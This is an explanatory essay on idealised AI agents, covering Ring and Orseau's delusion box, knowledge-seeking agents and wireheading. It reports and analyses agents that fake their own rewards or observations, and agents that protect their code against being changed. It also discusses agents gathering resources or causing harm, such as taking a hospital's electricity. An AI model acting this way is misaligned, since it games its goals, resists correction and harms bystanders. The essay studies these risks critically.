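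The 2011 agent assumed that its world contained no chance, so it could mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television forever. Each random pattern on the screen ruled out every program that predicted a different one. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes this with an agent that allows for chance and does not count noise as information. If all the agent's theories give the same odds for the next pattern, watching the screen can't help it choose between them. The new agent also avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

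### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could alter their own inputs. They compared four, all modelled on AIXI but with different goals:

- The reward-seeking agent adds up the rewards it receives over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to make a particular set of observations once, and the value of success halves with each step it takes.
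- The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future step.

Each agent has a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to change what it sees. At first the box changes nothing.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. It does so by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could expect without the box. This threshold rises with r, from two-thirds when r is 0.5 to about 91% when r is 0.9.

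The goal-seeking agent also cheats. Suppose achieving its goal in the world would take 10 steps, while using the box to fake the right observations would take 3. Success is worth 1/1,024 after 10 steps and 1/8 after 3, so faking is better even if the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

The prediction-seeking agent makes the box show it something completely predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. It then never makes a mistake, because it no longer observes the world. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can leave the rest of its view intact and change only the reward, whereas the other two agents that cheat lose sight of the real world.

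The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the box, because it can't learn much from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended.

They then let the world read and rewrite each agent's code, so that an agent can in effect die. They also introduce a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. They argue that, in a simple case, the ideal reward-seeking agent acts exactly like the survival agent. It can get the maximum reward from the box for as long as its code stays the same, so the only remaining risk is that something might change that code.

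The prediction-seeking agent also has reason to preserve itself, but it has to observe the world to see danger coming, and this leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then turn to the box. It might instead pursue its real goal, depending on what that goal is and which course is more dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs the code to investigate anything, and this makes it more cautious. But it needs more than survival, because an agent can be completely safe without learning anything.

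These results are only suggestive. Ring and Orseau call most of them "arguments" instead of proofs, and their agents are ideals that no computer could run. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent and the box covers only a version that already knows what each action will lead to. Their model also contains no resources, whereas a real agent with an endless supply of fake reward would still need a working computer and electricity, and might want guards and spare parts.

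The prediction-seeking agent uses its prediction score to choose actions, whereas Scientist AI's developers would use a score only to adjust the system's parameters, on data it can't influence. An archive of weather records would be an excellent training set for a predictor of that kind, but a prediction-seeking agent might avoid places with weather because weather is hard to predict.

One way to keep other agents out of the delusion box is to define their goals over a model of the world instead of over their inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach by comparing such agents to people who care about their health and relationships, and so would not want to replace them with pleasant illusions. The agent does need an accurate model, because a serious error, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, can be a more urgent danger than self-delusion.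 The approach seems sensible, but it also removes a limit on the agent's need for resources, since an agent that would have settled for the illusion of a million paperclips now needs enough wire to make a million real ones.

### From knowledge to instruments, energy and computing time

Whether a curious agent will want resources such as a laboratory depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Buying a telescope teaches an agent almost nothing about the stars until it uses the telescope, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate information gain would keep using the instruments it already has. An agent that values what it will know in a year could have good reason to spend most of that year raising money for a telescope. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is of this second kind, because it values only what it will know at a future step.

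The resources such a system needs also depend on the questions it is built to answer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system gathering knowledge about mathematics mainly needs computing time, while one gathering knowledge about disease also needs laboratories and patients. Zitnik envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, which would leave them in control of the spending. That control would weaken if a company gave the AI its own budget and a robotic laboratory.

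Knowledge can also become harder to gain as it accumulates. Suppose an agent wants to know how biased a nearly fair coin is. After 100 tosses, its estimate will typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points. Halving the error takes 400 tosses in total, and halving it again takes 1,600. Each halving adds about one bit of knowledge but requires three times as many new tosses as the agent has already made. An agent that weighs each bit against the tosses it requires will stop before long. An agent that cares only about knowledge, and has nothing else left to investigate, will keep tossing and may look for a machine that tosses the coin faster.

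Orseau's formulas contain no such cost. They also put no limit on how much the agent can calculate, so the ideal agent has no use for more computing time. Any version people could build would need a lot of it, and would have to choose between calculating more and exploring more. More resources could help with either.

The formulas also leave out harm to anyone else. Setting fire to a chemical plant would be informative, and the 2013 agent would avoid doing so only if it expected the fire to trap it. This weakens Ring and Orseau's suggestion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would not deceive itself, but it might still take electricity that a hospital needed.

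The five cases below assume that nobody has connected the system to software that acts on its answers.

| System | What it holds | What it chooses | Does resource gathering follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An archive | Records | Nothing | No. It grows only if people add to it. |
| A fixed predictor | A learned model of the world | Its lines of thought, at most | No, provided its training left it with no hidden goal. |
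| A predictor that picks its own experiments | A model and a list of open questions | The next experiment | Only if it plans several experiments ahead and can obtain equipment itself. People may gather resources on its behalf. |
| A knowledge-seeking agent | Weighted theories of its world | Any action that will teach it more | Probably, if it is patient and more equipment would help. It has no point at which it knows enough while anything remains to learn. |
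| An agent with another goal | Whatever it has learned that helps | Actions that serve the goal | It depends on the goal, on what resources cost the agent, and on whether it can be content with enough. |
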